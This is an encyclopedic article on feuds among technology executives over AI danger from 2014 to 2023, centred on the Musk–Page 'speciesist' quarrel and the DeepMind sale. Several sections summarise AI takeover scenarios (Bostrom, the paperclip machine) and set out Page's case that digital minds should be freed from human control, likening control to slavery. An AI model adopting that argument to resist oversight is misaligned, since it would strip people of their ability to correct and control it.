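# Public feuds among technology executives over AI danger, 2014–2023

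## Who the executives were and what they disagreed about

Between 2014 and 2023, a small group of technology executives and investors quarrelled over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity and who should control it. Elon Musk was central to most of these disputes. He argued with Larry Page of Google about whether it would matter if machines replaced people, with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook about whether it was responsible to frighten the public, with Jack Ma of Alibaba about whether machines could ever surpass humans, and with his fellow founders of the AI laboratory OpenAI about control. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, joined in 2023 with an essay attacking those who warned of danger. Some of the quarrels took place on Twitter or at conferences, while others took place over dinner or by email and outsiders learned of them years later.

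### The people

Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX throughout these years. He also invested early in the British AI company DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and, from 2023, owned a competitor, xAI. Page, who co-founded Google, was its chief executive in 2014 and then headed its parent company, Alphabet, until 2019. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalries, reports that the two had been friends for more than a decade and that Musk joked about sleeping on Page's sofa after a night of video games.

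Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, founded DeepMind with two colleagues in 2010 and continued to run it after Google bought it in January 2014. Sam Altman was head of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, when he and Musk planned OpenAI. He later became OpenAI's chief executive. Their co-founders included Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher who came from Google. Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Facebook (Meta since 2021), had his own AI laboratory, led by the researcher Yann LeCun.

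Ma and Andreessen had less direct ties to AI. Ma co-founded the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba and stepped down as its executive chairman in September 2019, less than two weeks after he debated Musk in Shanghai. Andreessen helped write one of the first popular web browsers in the 1990s and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. There is no agreed test for it. When DeepMind's founders were seeking investment in 2010, they used the term to mean a machine that could do anything the brain could do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it in terms of economically valuable work, which is easier to measure but leaves out much of what the brain does.

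Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that no human can beat does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. Musk usually calls superintelligence "digital superintelligence".

An existential risk is a risk that humans will go extinct, or will survive but permanently lose any say in what happens to them. The term excludes harms such as lost jobs and car crashes, and the executives were not always talking about the same kind of harm. When Page discussed the drawbacks of AI in the summer of 2014, he talked about employment, whereas Musk talked about extinction a few weeks later. Page pointed out that nine in ten people used to be farmers, and he expected a "time of abundance" with more hours for family and personal interests, *Silicon Valley Sharknado* reported in July (Dowd, 2014).

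### 2014: a book and two warnings

*Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, prompted Musk to speak publicly about the danger of AI. It came out in Britain on 3 July 2014. As outlined in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book argues that humans dominate animals with stronger muscles or sharper claws because humans have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas, for example, now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on machines in the same way.

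Bostrom himself noted that the comparison with gorillas fails in one respect, because people will build the machine and so can act first, an advantage gorillas did not have with human beings. He doubted that people would find it easy to use this advantage well. He argued that a system far cleverer than its makers would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of whatever goals it happened to have.

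Hassabis had raised the danger of AI with Musk in 2012, on a visit to the SpaceX factory. On 3 August 2014 (2 August in some American time zones), Musk recommended Bostrom's book to his Twitter followers and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet the same day, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and added that this role looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced both tweets. The first was about danger in general, but the second was about the idea that humanity's role in history might be to switch on its replacement, which Musk and Page fell out over.

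Musk made his October remarks at a symposium of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), on the Friday before Kedmey (2014) reported them on 27 October in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Someone in the audience asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and whether the technology was anywhere near ready. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he answered neither question and talked about the danger instead. He said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," which made the headlines. He compared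 this to stories in which the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, but fails.

Musk hedged more than the headlines suggested. He presented his view as a guess, qualified it with "probably", and made only one practical request, which was for oversight. He described an overconfident man but didn't explain why people would fail to control AI. Bostrom did offer an explanation. Fourteen months later, Musk helped found OpenAI.

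The physicist Stephen Hawking had also published an essay on the subject in the spring of that year. But Musk ran two technology companies and kept returning to the theme, and in November he said when he expected the danger to arrive. As a result, he was the one other executives felt they had to answer.

### The four questions

The executives disagreed on four questions: whether machines will surpass people, whether it matters if machines replace us, who should control them, and whether public warnings do harm. An answer to one doesn't settle the others, so dividing the executives into optimists and pessimists hides most of what they were arguing about. Musk had different opponents on each question.

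Of the executives, Ma most plainly doubted that machines would surpass people. He told Musk in 2019 that people would stay ahead of the machines they made. In early 2016 Zuckerberg said that machines would always be subservient to people and never "superhuman", with the condition "Unless we really mess something up", according to a New York Times email preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Specialists seemed to disagree just as widely. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where a moderator asked nine panellists in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Eight said yes. Musk, last in line, said no, and the room laughed because everyone knew he was joking. Yet Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called worry about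 superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The two reports are compatible, because superintelligence could be possible but too remote to plan for. The panel was also not a random sample of the field, since the meeting's host, the Future of Life Institute, exists to discuss existential risks.

Page and Musk agreed that machines would probably surpass people, but disagreed about whether that would be bad. According to Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Page saw it as the next stage of evolution and asked why consciousness in a machine would be worth less than consciousness in a person. Musk thought human consciousness was rare and should be preserved. Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours their own species simply because it is their own. No forecast or experiment could have settled the disagreement,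 because it was about values.

Executives who agreed on nearly everything else disagreed about who should control AI. Musk told Hassabis that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that in that case it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI grew from the reasoning that if AI is dangerous and nobody can prevent it, the best remaining protection is to have the right people build it, which makes fear of the technology a reason to race for it. The weak point in this reasoning is the choice of the right people. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", their phrase for one person or company holding unchecked control of AGI, but they had come to fear the same thing from Musk. In 2017 they told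 him by email that the company structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes that email, and the "AGI dictatorship" line is among the court exhibits indexed by Tech Emails, an online archive of executives' correspondence.

The executives also disagreed about whether to raise the alarm in public. Zuckerberg said in 2017 that panic so early in the technology's development could put at risk the benefits of self-driving cars and medical AI, and he called Musk's talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible". Andreessen went further in 2023 and treated the whole fear as a moral panic that could lead to harmful regulation. Musk wrote in a private note in April 2016 that any powerful technology is a "double-edged sword" and that it would be foolish to assume AI had only one edge.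 Hassabis took the danger seriously but disliked the way Musk talked about it. He told Metz that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He thought the threat had not yet arrived and wanted researchers to use the time to prepare for it.

### The clashes in order

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' emails and text messages public. Much of what is known about the private quarrels comes from those files, from books, or from reporters who later interviewed people who were there.

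| Date | What happened | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind after Musk tries to stop the sale | Sale public; Musk's attempt told in books |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk compares AI with nuclear weapons | Public, on Twitter |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk speaks of "summoning the demon" | Public, at MIT |
| 19 November 2014 | Zuckerberg and his researchers try over dinner to change Musk's mind | Private until Metz reported it in June 2018 |
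| July 2015 | Page calls Musk a speciesist at Musk's birthday party | Private; later books, press interviews and testimony |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others launch OpenAI as a counterweight to Google | Launch public; planning emails in court files |
| Early 2016 | Zuckerberg calls Musk's fears "hysterical" | Public, in Germany |
| July 2017 | Zuckerberg calls the warnings irresponsible; Musk calls his understanding "limited" | Public, on Facebook and Twitter |
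| August 2017 to February 2018 | OpenAI's founders fight over control and Musk leaves | Departure public; the fight in press reports and court files |
| December 2018 | Musk writes that OpenAI's chance of being relevant is 0% | Private email, later a court exhibit |
| August 2019 | Ma and Musk debate whether machines can surpass people | Public, on stage in Shanghai |
| Late 2022 | Musk complains to Altman of a "bait and switch" over OpenAI's valuation | Private text, later a court exhibit |
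| February 2023 | Musk attacks OpenAI and summons Altman to a meeting | Attacks public; meeting told by Isaacson; Altman's hurt reply in court files |
| March 2023 | Musk signs an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months | Public |
| June 2023 | Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World* | Public |

Until 2023, the executives' public clashes were mostly about whether the danger was real and whether to talk about it. They fought over who should have the power almost entirely in private, and those fights became public only later. In the summer of 2017, readers could follow Zuckerberg and Musk insulting each other, but they couldn't have known that Musk was also bargaining for control of OpenAI.

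Emails written at the time are the strongest private evidence, because the executives were trying to persuade one another and had no jury in mind. But the published emails are a selection, and OpenAI (2024) released one batch during Musk's lawsuit to support its own side, under the headline "Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit". Recollection is weaker evidence. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court in April 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. He was suing the company at the time, however, and had a strong reason to attribute its founding to a high-minded cause. The jury sided with OpenAI the following month.

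Even the date of that insult is uncertain. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. Metz, Weise and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it at his 44th birthday party in July 2015, and Musk also spoke of 2015 in his testimony. The later date has better support, so the table uses it. A quarrel in 2013 could explain why Musk tried to stop Page from acquiring DeepMind, but one in July 2015 would have come after both the acquisition and Altman's first email to Musk about starting a laboratory to rival Google.

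## Larry Page and Elon Musk on whether machines may replace people

### The night in Napa Valley

In July 2015 Musk's wife at the time, Talulah Riley, threw a three-day party for his 44th birthday at a resort in Napa Valley, California. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Page sat down near a fire pit and began to argue about AI. Some of the thirty or more guests moved closer to hear Page, who spoke in a whisper because of a vocal cord ailment. According to Metz and colleagues, he said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best of them won. Musk replied that humanity would then be doomed. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist". Many of the guests were startled or amused, and went to bed thinking they had heard another of the odd debates common at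 Silicon Valley parties.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, was a guest and published his account six years before the newspaper did. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) dates the evening to 18 July 2015 and recalls having dinner with Page and their wives. They discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring. Page's argument with Musk started later, after cocktails, and drew a growing crowd into the early hours.

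Tegmark remembers Page arguing that evolution leads naturally from biological to digital life and that this is a good thing. Page thought all would almost certainly go well if people gave digital minds their freedom and didn't try to stop or enslave them. He worried that "AI paranoia" would delay this future and that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking him for details, such as why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as looking down on a form of life merely because it is made of silicon and not carbon.

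Tegmark's account is the best available evidence. He was there, he gives an exact day, and he published two years after the event, long before Musk sued OpenAI and had a legal reason to tell the story. He wasn't neutral, since his institute promotes research on AI safety and Musk had attended its first large conference that January. But he described Page as thoughtful and eloquent despite disagreeing with him, so he probably didn't distort Page's view to make it look worse.

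### The date and the retellings

Tegmark gives an exact day, which is further evidence against Isaacson's date of 2013. Musk and Page may well have had the same argument more than once, because Musk says he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and that they discussed AI dozens of times. However, Isaacson also describes a birthday party in Napa Valley and the same insult, so he is most likely describing the same event and has the year wrong.

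Musk already distrusted Page before the 2015 party. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, quotes Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in the spring of 2015. Vance reported Musk's fear that Page, without meaning any harm, "may very well be working on the end of mankind". So the insult can't have started Musk's fear, though it may have strengthened it.

Musk has told the story at least three times. In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that when he asked Page how he would make sure humanity was all right, Page called him a speciesist. In *Like Elon Musk, I’m a speciesist and proud of it*, O'Neill approvingly quotes the rest of the story, in which Musk said he was "fully a speciesist" and asked Page, "What are you?" Under oath in April 2026, Musk added that Page had predicted a utopia and had called him a speciesist when he worried about the risks.

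Musk told the story again on 1 December 2026, on a podcast from Tablet magazine. The fullest version is in an edited Chinese transcript, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In it, Musk says he told Page in front of many friends that they had to make sure the future would still have people in it, not just machine consciousness. He says Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and he asked which team Page was on.

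| Account | When told | Date given for the quarrel | What Page argued | How Musk answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, a guest | 2017 | 18 July 2015 | Digital life is the next step in evolution, and free digital minds will almost certainly turn out well | Asked why Page was so sure |
| Musk on Fox News | April 2023 | Not stated | Wanted digital superintelligence as soon as possible | "What are you?" |
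| Isaacson | September 2023 | 2013 | A conscious machine would be worth as much as a person | "I am pro-human" |
| Metz and colleagues | December 2023 | July 2015 | People will merge with machines, and the best intelligence will win | Humanity would be doomed |
| Musk in court | April 2026 | 2015 | AI will bring utopia | Worried that Page ignored the risks |
| Musk on the Tablet podcast | December 2026 | A birthday in Napa, no year | Favouring humans is a prejudice | Asked which team Page was on |

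Tegmark and the Times reporters both describe the party, the long argument in front of other guests and the use of the word "specieist", so these details don't depend on Musk's memory. But Tegmark may have been one of the two guests the reporters interviewed, in which case the two accounts are not independent.

Musk's snappy replies are less certain, because they change from one telling to the next and Tegmark doesn't report any of them. In Tegmark's account, Musk mostly asks questions. Musk himself said that the insult was "the last straw" and that Page hoped to create a "digital god", which seems to be Musk's own description of what Page wanted.

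The cause of the insult is also uncertain, and this affects how one judges Page. Musk says he told Page that humans should go on existing, and Page objected. According to Tegmark, Page objected to the idea that silicon life is inferior. Someone could easily reject that idea without objecting to human survival. Page appears very optimistic in Tegmark's account, but indifferent to whether people survive in Musk's.

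Page doesn't appear to have answered in public. His remarks about Musk from the years before the quarrel are friendly. At a TED event in 2014, Page said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called "a worthy goal". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he didn't care whether humanity continued. He could have changed his mind in the following year, but nobody has reported that he did.

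The friendship ended soon afterwards, though the argument about machines may not have been the main reason. Musk told Isaacson that Page felt betrayed when Musk recruited Sutskever from Google, and that Page "refused to hang out with me anymore".

### The case for digital successors

Page never wrote his argument down, so the best version of it must come from what others heard him say and from people who share his outlook. Tegmark calls that outlook "digital utopianism" and counts among its supporters the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding good results). The title of Moravec's 1988 book on the subject, *Mind Children*, suggests that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and most parents hope their children will outlive them and do better.

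Page asked about consciousness in a machine to make the point that what counts is the mind, not the material it runs on. On this view, a person matters because they can think, feel, want things and be hurt, and it would be strange if these abilities counted only in beings made of carbon. If surgeons could replace a patient's damaged nerve cells with electronic ones that did exactly the same job, few people would say that the patient mattered a little less after each operation.

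Page also said that digital life was the next stage of evolution. Tegmark, who is not a digital utopian, develops the idea more fully than Page's critics usually do. A bacterium's body and behaviour can change only through generations of natural selection. People inherit their bodies but learn most of their behaviour. Tegmark estimates that a person's DNA holds about a gigabyte of information, and the connections in a person's brain about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much. Machines could also redesign their bodies. If most of what makes up a person is learned, a machine that had learned from human culture would inherit much of what makes people human without sharing their genes.

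Page thought life should spread through the galaxy and would have to be digital to do so. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and a human crew in any spacecraft built so far would die of old age long before arriving. A machine could switch itself off for the journey. Anyone who thinks a galaxy full of thought and feeling would be better than an empty one therefore has a reason to want digital minds, and perhaps not to delay them.

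Finally, if machines did have minds like ours, controlling them would raise a serious moral problem. People who propose to confine such minds, or to make them work for humans forever, have to explain how this would differ from slavery. Page had noticed this problem, which Musk's side missed because it has tended to treat control as a purely technical matter.

### Musk's reply

In Isaacson's account, Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, and Page thought this was sentimental. Taken literally, Musk's reply doesn't answer Page, because if machines could be conscious too, consciousness could continue without humans. To answer him, Musk would need a reason to care about human consciousness in particular.

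Musk could say that people are entitled to prefer their own kind. He seems to have meant this in 2023, when Tucker Carlson asked him about the belief that "all consciousness should be treated equally, whether that is digital or biological", and Musk said he disagreed. Most people think parents may put their own children first, and loyalty to humanity could work the same way. But parents can do this without believing that other children are worth less. Loyalty would allow Musk to side with humanity, but it would not show that Page was wrong about the value of machine minds.

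O'Neill, who writes for the British online magazine Spiked, offers a different defence. He argues that no machine will ever know consciousness, joy or pain. If he is right, humans do matter more than machines, but because they are conscious rather than because of their species. A conscious creature from another planet would then have as strong a claim as a person. O'Neill calls himself a speciesist, but Page could accept his reason, and the two would really disagree about whether machines can be conscious.

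Uncertainty about machine consciousness gives Musk a better argument. People know that they are conscious, but nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is, since it might talk fluently about its feelings and have none. If humanity waited and machines turned out to have rich inner lives, the digital future would be delayed. If humanity gave way to machines that felt nothing, everything of value might be lost, even by Page's standard, since he too held that minds are what matter. It makes sense to go slowly because the second mistake couldn't be undone.

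If Page meant by his remark at dinner that it makes no difference whether machines are conscious, he gave up the main reason for thinking that their existence would be good. He may only have meant that a machine can be useful or dangerous without being conscious, which is true. Tegmark's summary is too short to show which he meant.

### From valuable machines to the end of humanity

Even if Page was right that a machine mind could be worth as much as a human one, it doesn't follow that human extinction would be acceptable. Equal worth doesn't give one person the right to kill another and take their house. The charge of speciesism doesn't justify extinction either. The word comes from arguments about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer uses it for a prejudice against the interests of other species. Those who agree with Singer want people to stop ignoring the suffering of pigs, but they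 don't conclude that people should die out to make room for pigs.

Natural selection favours whatever survives and copies itself, including smallpox, so it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the Times account, Page said the best intelligence would win a competition for resources, but "best" here could only mean best at winning resources. A machine that was very good at this might or might not be curious or kind. In Tegmark's account, Page was almost certain of a good outcome, but nobody reports him explaining why competition would produce one.

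The argument that digital life should spread through space doesn't require human extinction. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, and people live near one of them, so digital minds could have almost everything and still leave the Earth to its inhabitants. Those who want digital life to spread still have to explain why humans could not stay.

Some people have expressed views as extreme as those Musk attributed to Page. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discusses the quarrel and mentions Page alongside the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants to speed up technology as much as possible. One of their websites carried the statement: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." There is no record of Page saying anything similar.

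Alexander at first thought that no argument could resolve the disagreement between the two sides. He then noticed that he could end up on either side, depending on what the machines were like. In his optimistic story, future AIs have hopes that people would recognise. They live alongside people for a while, then leave to settle the galaxy, where they make art, quarrel about politics and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic story, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no consciousness, no art and no interest in philosophy. In both stories, digital successors replace humanity as the most capable form of life, but only the first gives Page what he wanted.

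Alexander asks what humanity's successors would need for their existence to be good. He puts consciousness first, because a universe without it might have no value. He suspects that only a few kinds of information processing might be conscious. In people, consciousness goes with brain waves, and AI systems have nothing similar. This is weak evidence, since brain waves might be a feature of brains rather than of consciousness, but it shows how little anyone knows about the question.

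He would also find successors easier to accept if they were separate individuals rather than one vast mind. Millions of copies of a model already run at the same time, though he doubts that a group of them would be more like a nation than a hive. He also wants successors to care about art, science and philosophy for their own sake, since even the paperclip machine would study physics to help it make paperclips. Music might be an accident of how human brains developed, and a system trained hard for one goal could lose it.

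Page's other answer was that people would merge with the machines, so no one would be replaced. This is the claim Alexander rejects most confidently. People haven't merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even where surgery could have made it possible. Chess is a closer comparison. For about ten years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. A person merged with an AI might likewise be useful for a short time and then hold the AI back.

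The objection applies equally to Musk, who relied on the same solution as Page. He founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly to tie AI closely to people, and he told the jury in 2026 that its purpose was "AI-human symbiosis".

In Alexander's hardest test, the successors have everything on his list. Astronomers spot an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes of their own. Alexander bets that even Page would say people should fight back if they can. He compares humanity to Native Americans facing English colonists, and says it would be very strange to call them racist for not wanting to be wiped out. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property that don't depend on being the cleverest. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI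 that didn't want to replace us by force.

The example is a good argument against machines conquering humanity, but a weaker one against humanity ending peacefully. Alexander's own optimistic story allows for humans dying out because they prefer the company of robots to that of other people, without anyone killing them or violating their rights. People who disagree about values would also disagree about this ending. Someone who cares only about the total good in the universe could accept it if the machines flourished, but someone who thinks humanity's history, languages and families are worth continuing would call it a disaster, however happy the machines were. Musk clearly holds the second view, since he complained to Isaacson in 2023 that people were not having enough children. Page's view of such an ending isn't known.

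Alexander ends by arguing that successors worth handing the future to will not appear by default, and that making them would take the same work as making AI that people could trust. Neither man seems to have made this point by the pool. If Alexander is right, Page had as much reason as Musk to want research on AI safety.

### What Musk says now

Musk has since moved somewhat closer to Page's view. In 2014 he hoped that humans were not merely the boot loader for digital superintelligence, but on 4 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026), a hostile column, quotes this and concludes that Musk no longer thinks it important to save humanity. The same week, Musk wrote that cruelty to something "that believes it is experiencing pain" was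 wrong, so he now gives at least some weight to what machines might feel.

Later that month, Musk said that Page might be right about exploring the galaxy by 2100 with self-replicating probes, according to Fraga's *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (2026). In an interview with Isaacson, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he also said that AI still threatened human survival and that people could not expect to stay in control of a superintelligence.

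But Novak's conclusion goes too far. On the Tablet podcast, Musk predicted that digital intelligence would outweigh biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but said that this was no reason for machines to replace people. He argued that people should remain as a backup because they have shown that they can adapt to life on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. The future he liked best was the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where vastly superior machines look after people and help them flourish. Page could agree with nearly all of this. If the machines proved robust, though, Musk's argument for a backup would weaken, and he would have to rely on the simpler answer he gives at the party in Isaacson's account, that he likes humanity.

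## The contest for control of DeepMind

### How Hassabis won Musk over

In 2010 few investors took AGI seriously, so Hassabis looked for those with unusual ideas about the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who led an online community preoccupied with AI's dangers, introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind.

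Thiel's firm had also invested in SpaceX, and in 2012 Hassabis met Musk at a conference the firm organised. Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX's rocket factory. Over lunch, Musk said he wanted a colony on Mars so that human consciousness would survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk's plan did not account for machines intelligent enough to build their own rockets and reach the colony.

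Musk sat silent for almost a minute, according to Isaacson, and soon afterwards invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work, though the stake didn't let him decide who owned the company. On CNBC in 2014, he gave the same reason for investing, saying that he hadn't done it to make a profit and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" (Fortune, 2017). By then Google had bought DeepMind and Musk had made money on his shares, so he had nothing to lose by saying this. But he normally refused to invest in companies he didn't run, which supports his explanation.

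Hassabis was raising money when he frightened Musk, but he and his co-founders seem to have believed what they told investors. They thought their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology, and Musk came to think much the same about himself. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the co-founders, told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in building a technology whose risks they recognized, since the goal was to reduce the harms without giving up the benefits.

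A few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Page. According to a LessWrong *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, treats this as bragging about an investment. The reviewer thinks it may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, a sale Musk tried to stop. Page later watched DeepMind's software play Atari games that it had taught itself, and wanted to be involved. Google would probably have noticed DeepMind without Musk, since both companies were soon bidding for the same scientists.

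### Why Hassabis sold

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind after an auction in late 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students had built a neural network that recognised everyday objects far better than earlier programs. The three offered themselves as a group to the highest bidder. DeepMind dropped out early, Microsoft dropped out twice, and Google won at $44 million, although the Chinese company Baidu was still willing to go higher. At such prices, a small London company like DeepMind could not expect to keep its own researchers.

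DeepMind was also running short of investors. By late 2012 Thiel had decided not to invest more, because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Hassabis disliked fundraising and wanted to do science. He also needed computing power, because DeepMind's AI learned by trial and error over enormous numbers of attempts.

Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it built. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did, but would not accept these conditions. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis also turned him down because, after talking to him, he concluded that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

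### Musk's attempt to stop Google

Musk learned of Google's plan at the end of 2013. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. At a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of selling to Google. Musk told Hassabis on the call that Page should not control the future of AI.

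Musk's *Complaint* (2024) against OpenAI repeats the story, but it doesn't corroborate Isaacson's account, because Musk's lawyers reused some of Isaacson's wording and the doubtful date he gives for the birthday quarrel. Mallaby also describes a bid by Musk, so there is little doubt that he made one. It is unclear how much he could have paid. With Thiel out, he would have needed other backers to compete with two of the richest firms in the world, which also wanted DeepMind.

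On 26 January 2014 the technology site Re/code reported that Google was buying DeepMind for $400 million, largely for its staff, and that Page had led the deal himself. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, passed the report on to roboticists the same day. Google confirmed the purchase but not the price, and the news agency AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million. Among later accounts, Thier gives $500 million, while Metz and colleagues and The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, give $650 million. The highest figure has the best support because it comes from long investigations rather than first-day news. Four hundred million pounds was worth roughly $660 million at the time, so some of the early reports may have confused the currencies,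 though that is a guess.

Hassabis made $136 million from the sale. He kept the laboratory in London and could work on more or less whatever he liked.

### The ethics board

The founders had asked for independent oversight, and Suleyman pressed Google hardest for it. In late 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* described the ethics board as still in preparation. It first met on 14 August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Musk, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended.

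Isaacson calls this the board's first and only meeting, and reports that Musk thought the board was worthless. That view is understandable, because Page and Schmidt ran the company that the board was supposed to keep in check, and Hassabis ran the laboratory. An independent board needs members with no stake in its decisions and some power to act on their objections, and nobody has described this board as having either.

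Musk had a conflict of interest too. On 24 June 2015, Altman emailed him a plan for a new laboratory that would create the first general AI, with Musk as one of five people governing it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that Musk answered "Agree on all". He reviewed DeepMind's safety plans seven weeks after agreeing to help start a competitor.

This also undermines part of Isaacson's story. He presents the meeting as a disappointment that led Musk to organise dinners about countering Google, to lobby President Obama and finally to turn to Altman. But Musk saw Obama in May 2015 and agreed to Altman's plan in June. If Metz and colleagues, who had three sources, have the right date for the meeting, the board's failure can't have driven Musk to start OpenAI.

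Hassabis thought Musk and Hoffman had betrayed him. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited the two men in good faith and that they exploited what they learned there to "double-cross him". The emails make the complaint about good faith look fair, at least in Musk's case, but they don't show that he took anything useful from the meeting. The plan for a rival predated the meeting, and its founders mainly needed researchers, whom they could find without a briefing from DeepMind.

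The board's failure hurt Hassabis more than it hurt Google. He had turned down a larger offer partly to get the board, and after the sale he could not make Google keep its promise. The ban on military use has also come under strain. In August 2026, Sen's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* described a bruising fight inside the laboratory over defence contracts.

### Whether Google was the right owner

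Hassabis had reasons beyond money for favoring Google. He hoped that the best AI researchers would work together on one careful team, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" vision. A team with no close competitor can stop when it sees something alarming, without worrying that someone less careful will finish first. On this view, splitting the talent between several laboratories makes everyone less safe, even if every laboratory means well. Google could pay for such a team and, unlike Facebook, had promised to let outsiders supervise it.

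Events supported the financial part of his case. Using Google's computers, DeepMind beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and later predicted the structures of almost all known proteins. Mallaby told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), that he was surprised by how well Google and Hassabis had fought back against OpenAI. Axios attributed this to DeepMind having a parent company with a steady supply of cash. DeepMind might have survived without a parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic, a laboratory that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, both raised enough money without selling themselves outright. But they took billions of dollars from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a laboratory operating at that scale could not really have stayed independent of the large technology companies.

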